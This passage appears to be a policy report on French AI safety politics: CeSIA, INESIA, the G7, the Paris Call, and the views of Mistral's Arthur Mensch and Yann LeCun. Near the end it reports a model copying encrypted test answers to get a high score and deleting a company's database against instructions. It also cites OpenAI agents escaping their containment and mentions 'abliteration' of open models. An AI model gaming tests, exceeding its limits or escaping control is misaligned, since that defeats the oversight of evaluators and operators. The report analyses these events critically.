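CeSIA's best opportunity was the creation of a French evaluation body. In its launch post, CeSIA wrote that it was advising the government on the project and had close links with LNE, which it expected to set up the new organisation. Just before the summit, the government announced INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. LNE, CeSIA's closest contact, became one of its four members, but the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers the institute with the economy ministry. The other members are ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a state team that analyses digital platforms.

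INESIA studies the effects and security of AI and develops ways to test systems for use in fields such as medicine, education and industry. It also represents France in the international network of AI safety institutes. The economy ministry said France needed tools to guarantee the security of AI "in order to support its development", according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). Because the government did not create a new legal entity, INESIA could start quickly with existing staff, but it depended on its members for people and money.

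CeSIA, a campaign group, has no formal role in INESIA, whose four members are all public bodies. Its advice may have influenced the institute's design, but nobody has published what that advice was.

### The G7 presidency and the OpinionWay poll

France's presidency of the G7 in 2026 gave CeSIA another chance to influence policy. The government had made "safe AI" the first of four priorities for the digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May. Shortly before the meeting, CeSIA published the OpinionWay poll it had commissioned and argued that the results gave France a democratic mandate to act.

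In CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, the main results are these:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed up AI development in France and Europe | 8% |
| Slow it down strongly or pause it temporarily | 42% |
| AI should put "safety, rights and ethics" first | 62% |
| AI should put "performance and innovation" first | 21% |
| Worried that AI could help design chemical or biological weapons | 78% |
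| Worried about losing control of some AI systems | 75% |

Nearly eight in ten respondents also supported international agreements to ban AI uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights. CeSIA reports that large majorities across the political spectrum backed every regulation in the survey, including compulsory independent audits and incident reporting.

CeSIA's summary gives no sample size or fieldwork dates, so readers cannot work out the margin of error. The first two answers account for only half of the respondents. CeSIA does not say what the other half chose, and many may have been content with the present pace. The question about bans was easy to agree with, because few people will defend AI that threatens human life. It would have been more informative to ask whether respondents would accept slower growth, or greater dependence on American models, in return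 for bans.

The poll is still useful evidence that Macron's promise to accelerate had little popular support. The 34-point gap between the first two answers is too large for sampling error to explain, even in a small survey. An independent survey with published questions would better measure the size of the majority.

The G7 ministers' agenda was much more modest than CeSIA's. France wanted its partners to recognise that people could use AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. It asked developers to report publicly, under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima Process, on how they manage risk, and started technical cooperation on detecting AI-generated content. The ministers mentioned loss of control only in a summary of Britain's 2023 summit. They also observed that international discussions had since shifted from safety towards innovation, but did not mention that the Paris summit was part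 of that shift.

At the leaders' summit in Evian in June, Macron urged democracies to cooperate on regulating advanced AI. The leaders discussed it with company executives over a working lunch. The University of Toronto's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch* (2026) gives the topic as the "safe, fast and efficient" deployment of AI, and French policy at the time had broadly the same aims.

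### A partial turn in late 2026

The French state did act on AI evaluation in the second half of the year. In August ANSSI, which was receiving many requests to assess AI systems, looked for an outside contractor to check its method for future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). In September Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the security and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The money comes from France 2030, the state's investment plan. It is a useful sum for academic research, but roughly one eight-thousandth of the infrastructure investment, much of it private, announced at the Paris summit.

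On 14 October Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI. Loupia (2026) pointed out in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* that companies' security obligations still depended on a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had not debated in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

The biggest step came on 9 November, when Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in person and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories were six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A later list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The United States, China,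 Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut the models down, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agreed to publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format so others can compare them.

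Two passages went further than the French position in May. The signatories named loss of control as a risk they should manage together. They also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", altering an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They offered no remedy for it, and the promise about shutdowns covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies that other people have downloaded.

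*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported CeSIA's response that the Paris Call lacked teeth. The text supports this criticism. The signatories set no common limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise, and they agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate". They also promised to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incident reporting would help. Some of CeSIA's closest allies nevertheless endorsed the text. The first list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Bengio's LawZero, but not CeSIA.

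CeSIA had been asking for several of these things for two years, including independent evaluation and closer international cooperation, but so had many others. The signatories cite the Seoul commitments, the G7 meeting in Evian and the Security Council's session in September as groundwork. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July had also given every government a reason to act. CeSIA's contacts may have helped French officials understand the problem sooner, but the timing suggests that outside events were the main cause.

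France also kept competing in AI. On 3 December eight European groups agreed in Paris to work together to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). Four days later INESIA published its first work. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presented it as part of France's attempt to gain influence in AI security while the country remained far behind the United States and China in building models.

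## Mistral AI, Yann LeCun and the French case against AI risk

France's best chance of narrowing that gap is Mistral AI, which develops language models in Paris. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023. They had worked for large American technology companies and expected a few such companies to dominate AI. Ministers who want France to have its own AI need Mistral to succeed, so they have good reason to listen to Mensch, its chief executive.

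In May 2026 Mensch testified under oath to a National Assembly inquiry into France's dependence on foreign digital technology. According to the official record of the hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said Mistral had 1,000 employees and a valuation of €12 billion, and was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. Its customers include the state's digital directorate, the employment agency France Travail and the armed forces ministry. Mensch estimated that about 20% of its software revenue came from public bodies, including about 10% from French ones.

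One of Mistral's public partners is the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy commission. In June the CEA (2026) renewed its agreement with Mistral on Maïa, an experimental AI platform for the commission's 22,000 staff. The two have worked together for more than two years. The CEA, which does nuclear research, calls the platform "sovereign" and stresses that it protects sensitive data.

### Mensch at the National Assembly

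Mensch drew on Mistral's experience in his warning about jobs. He said its engineers no longer write code but describe what they want to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. He claimed that the company had doubled its productivity in six months, while its use of AI cost the equivalent of 10% of its payroll. He expected smaller gains elsewhere, but thought that some occupations would almost disappear and that unemployment might rise in some fields. He also expected income to shift from workers to the owners of capital, who are mostly outside Europe. He called the situation "explosive", citing competition for electricity and a growing trade deficit as further problems.

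Mensch's figures are rough. He assumed that all European employers would soon copy Mistral and spend 10% of their payroll on AI, which gave him about €1 trillion a year. Later in the hearing he put the total at €8 trillion, based on €10,000 a year for each of 400 million people, but those numbers multiply to €4 trillion. His warning also helps Mistral, because he proposes that Europe buy more European AI.

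CeSIA covered the hearing in one sentence of its newsletter, *Téléphone rouge*, noting that Mensch had warned of unemployment and inflation while complaining of "burdensome" European regulation. The summary makes him sound more inconsistent than he was. His main complaint was that Europe has no single market, so Mistral had to open a separate legal entity in about ten countries and learn each one's tax and employment law. He also objected to the overlap between the AI Act, data protection law and copyright law.

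Mistral employs five people to deal with compliance, or one in 200 of its staff. Mensch admitted that the company could manage this, but feared that the rules would drive new entrepreneurs to the United States. He argued that regulation favours large companies, which can absorb the cost and send more lobbyists to Brussels. This is a reasonable objection to rules that apply to every start-up, but a much weaker one to the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, which cover only a handful of leading providers. Mistral has been more accommodating than Mensch's testimony might suggest, signing the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 and the Paris Call in November 2026.

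He also wanted governments to concentrate their spending on European AI, as he said the United States had done with its own technology since the 1940s.

Mensch declined to set his own limits on military uses. He said that a company has no legitimate authority to tell the army how it may use its tools, and that France needs AI in autonomous systems to deter countries such as Russia. Anthropic, by contrast, had refused some military uses of its models. There is a good democratic argument for Mensch's position, but it depends on governments having set limits, and they have set few. As CeSIA pointed out in early 2026, the AI Act exempts military uses, and neither the EU nor its member states formally ban weapons that kill without human control. In February 2025 France sponsored a declaration that machines must never make the decision to kill, but it is not binding and has 27 signatories.

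### Hacking and open models

CeSIA is in contact with Mistral, which took part in its round tables before the Paris summit and employs some alumni of the ML4Good training course. But the two organisations disagree about how dangerous powerful models are and who should be able to download them.

In tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview reportedly found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems, and Anthropic restricted access to about twenty companies. Mensch accused an American competitor, evidently Anthropic, of "marketing of fear". He told the Assemblée nationale that the hacking abilities of every developer's models had been rising linearly and predictably for six months, and that Mistral's models could find all the flaws publicly attributed to Mythos.

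CeSIA, which had praised Anthropic's caution, also predicted that other companies would soon release similar models, and OpenAI did so about two weeks later. CeSIA was much more alarmed by this than Mensch. It cited an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the length of hacking operations leading models can complete alone doubles every five months. The newest models were ahead of that trend.

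Mensch's claim about his own models is also less reassuring than he intended. A flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it, so Mistral may not have matched Mythos. If it has, an open-weight version would give anyone who downloaded it the same ability.

Mistral's first model was open, and Mensch said the benefit was that anyone could take it, modify it and run it wherever they liked. He called this a way to decentralise AI and displace established companies. CeSIA worries about misuse because anyone can modify and run an open model.

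Mensch and CeSIA are both uneasy about depending on American companies for cybersecurity. Mensch thought it unthinkable to let Mythos scan the French army's code. CeSIA complained that a few companies create new threats and then make everyone rely on their models for protection. Mensch wants a strong French developer, while CeSIA wants governments to cooperate before criminals get tools that overwhelm existing defences. France could do both, but CeSIA's task would be harder if Mistral openly released a model with abilities like those of Mythos.

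### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun has a more scientific reason for doubting CeSIA's fears. He is a French computer scientist who helped invent convolutional networks, one of the foundations of modern AI. In July 2025, while still chief AI scientist at Meta, he set out his views in a public interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson. Digital Watch transcribed the interview in *Steering the future of AI* (2025).

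LeCun first argued that language models, though useful, were a "dead end" for reaching human-level intelligence, because they could not adequately understand the physical world, remember things persistently, reason or plan. He gave two causes. First, a language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and does the same amount of computation for each one, however hard the question is. People think longer about hard questions, usually by imagining what would happen in different situations. Second, text contains too little information about the world. LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in as much information through sight as the largest language models have from all the public text on the internet.

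He proposed an alternative called JEPA, or joint embedding predictive architecture. Developers have long tried to teach AI about the world by having it predict the next frames of a video. LeCun says this works badly because most visual details are unpredictable. He could not see his audience during the interview, for example, but could guess that most of the seats were full, though not what each person looked like. A JEPA system first converts the video into a simpler, abstract description and then predicts how that description will change. Developers hope that it will learn how objects behave without having to predict details such as the pattern of a carpet. The result is a "world model", which a machine could use to predict the effects of its actions before taking them.

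LeCun said that it would take at least five years, perhaps ten, to be on a good path towards human-level AI, and probably longer than people expected, though he did not think it was centuries away. He thought progress would be gradual, through systems about as clever as a rat or a cat, which would leave time to make them safe.

LeCun also thought the new systems would be easier to control. Developers would give each one an objective and guardrails, and it could only pursue the objective within those guardrails. He called this "safe by construction". He conceded that nobody yet knew how to design the objectives and guardrails, but believed that engineers could solve the problem. He thought an AI system was about as likely to seriously harm people as one's next flight was to blow up.

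Finally, he argued for openness. Open software runs much of the internet, and he said it is safer because more people look for faults. Outside researchers can also study an open model more thoroughly. He was more afraid that a handful of companies in California or China would control the assistants through which people get all their information. He argued that restricting open research would not keep ideas from rivals for long and would slow the West down. He added that 12 of the 13 people who built the first version of Llama, Meta's open model, worked in Paris.

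LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI, to develop world models. CeSIA reported without comment that AMI had raised €900 million, slightly less than Mistral planned to spend on research and development in 2026. Jean Ponce, an ENS professor who has worked with LeCun on world models, discussed them in April with Opecst, the French parliament's office for evaluating science and technology. According to Opecst's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026), he said the models had handled some fairly simple robotics tasks but that developers still mostly trained them to simulate how things move. He thought it was too early to tell whether the models would fulfil their promise.

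### How the premises have held up

Language models have improved much more than LeCun expected. In 2024 he told Opecst that progress would slow. At the hearing in April 2026, Patrick Pérez, who runs the Paris laboratory Kyutai, told Opecst that in one year the models had gone from primary-school to university level in some subjects. They improved partly because developers had taught them to break hard questions into steps and take longer to answer. LeCun is right that each token gets the same computation, but a model can now produce thousands of tokens before it answers.

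Mathematics is a hard test of LeCun's claim about reasoning. Later in the same month as his 2025 interview, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their experimental models had each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Pérez told Opecst that models could also assist with advanced research in mathematics and other sciences. In the interview, LeCun had made an exception for mathematics, and perhaps coding, as special cases in which people do think on paper. But Olympiad problems are new to the contestants and require proofs with many steps, so a model that can solve them is clearly reasoning in a way that matters.

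The evidence on planning and the physical world is less one-sided. Mensch testified that within the previous six months it had become possible to leave an agent working on a task all day, which takes a fair amount of planning. Robots are a harder case. Ponce told Opecst that a robot needs both perception and planning, and that being 90% sure of what it sees is not enough, because a mistake can break the machine or hurt someone. LeCun may still be right that world models will make better robots.

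This matters for safety because LeCun's optimism rests on his expectation that dangerous abilities would arrive with a new kind of system that developers could control by design. He said current language models have no real objectives apart from the user's prompt, which he called "a very weak specification". If language models become very powerful first, companies will be using systems that lack the safeguards he was counting on.

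LeCun's comparison with aircraft has a similar weakness. Thompson pointed out that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries. LeCun replied that AI for medicine and cars already has to pass official tests, and that chatbots don't need them because the risk of major harm is small. That position was easier to defend in 2025 than after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. CeSIA uses the same comparison to argue for regulation, and it makes the stronger argument, since planes became safe through decades of engineering under strict supervision.

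LeCun's argument for openness is stronger. Researchers do need access to models, and the danger of a few companies controlling information does not depend on how intelligent the models become. But the analogy with open software is limited, because most users want the update when programmers fix a fault in a web browser, while someone who has removed the safeguards from a downloaded AI model has no reason to put them back.

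### The 2024 AI commission

LeCun and Mensch had already helped to shape official thinking in France as members of a 15-person commission, which the government appointed in September 2023 to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". The other members included Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised Mistral, and Luc Julia, who co-created Apple's assistant Siri and wrote a book whose title means "Artificial Intelligence Does Not Exist". The members served in a personal capacity and approved the commission's report as a majority consensus, so it does not show what each of them thought about extreme risks.

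The first chapter of the commission's report, which the government published on info.gouv.fr in March 2024, is called "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". The commission answered "No" to the question of whether people should be afraid of AI, but recommended vigilance. It compared fears of AI with early fears of trains and electricity, some of which were imaginary and some justified. It considered threats to humanity's existence hypothetical and said they might never materialise. But, much like CeSIA, it wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and spot new risks.

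This was a defensible view in early 2024, but the commission handled the opposing case carelessly. It described a statement by AI experts comparing the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, but in the footnote it cited a different open letter, which called for a pause in AI development. It also mentioned a survey in which 68% of French people wanted such a pause, but treated the result mainly as a sign of fear.

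Later evidence has weakened some of the commission's more specific judgements. It saw nothing to suggest that AI would permanently favour cybercriminals over defenders, as long as the defenders used it too. That may still be right in the long run, but CeSIA has since cited data from the website Zero Day Clock showing that the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack fell from about a year in 2020 to a day in 2026. The commission also thought that AI made biological weapons no easier to produce than an online search did. In May 2026 CeSIA reported that researchers at Stanford and MIT had shown that ordinary chatbots could help people make lethal pathogens and plan an attack with them. This is a warning, but it does not prove the commission wrong, because a chatbot's instructions do not give anyone the skill to carry them out in a laboratory.

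Some people who doubt that language models are intelligent still worry about controlling them. Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor at Sorbonne University, told Opecst in April 2026 that reasoning models create only "a sort of illusion of reasoning". He also asked whether humans would always be able to control AI, and called the safety work that a M. Grimonpont was about to present "very important". The presenter was presumably Arthur Grimonpont, CeSIA's head of editorial. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria listed loss of control among the questions raised by AI agents.

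### CeSIA's case for taking the risks seriously

CeSIA usually starts its arguments with things that have already gone wrong. Its newsletter has a regular column on incidents, "Pièces à conviction" ("exhibits"). In one entry, CeSIA described how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 detected that it was being tested, found the source code online, got around the encryption and copied the answers. In another, CeSIA reported that the same model, working as a programming assistant, had deleted a company's internal database and all its backups despite explicit instructions not to.

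Markov Grey and Segerie connect such incidents to larger dangers in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). They divide the risks into misuse; misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its developers did not want; and systemic risks, in which society gradually comes to depend on AI and loses control of its own affairs. Competition between companies and a lack of coordination make all three worse.

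The French commission had also used three categories: misuse, systemic risk and "imperfection", which covered mistakes such as a chatbot inventing legal cases. The commission expected technical progress to remove some of these mistakes, and it has. But the model that copied the answers had found a clever way to get a high score, not made a mistake of this kind. A less capable model could not have done this, so better technology can make misalignment worse.

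The same example is awkward for LeCun, who wants AI systems that can do nothing but pursue their objective within guardrails. Developers would still have to choose an objective that captures what they want and think of every shortcut the guardrails should rule out. The test's designers had encrypted the answers, but this did not prevent a shortcut.

Segerie's larger claim is that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's means of controlling it. He made this case in a talk in Paris in February 2026, where he discussed the spread of biotechnology that could be weaponized and AI agents that deceive their users (ai-phi, *Are We Losing Control?*, 2026). The incidents in CeSIA's newsletter only partly support the claim. They show that certain failures are possible, but an editor chose them because they were alarming, and they don't show how often models behave well. A company can restore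 a database if it has a separate backup, whereas a permanent loss of control would require a system to resist every attempt to stop it. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July is stronger evidence, because they got out of an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them.
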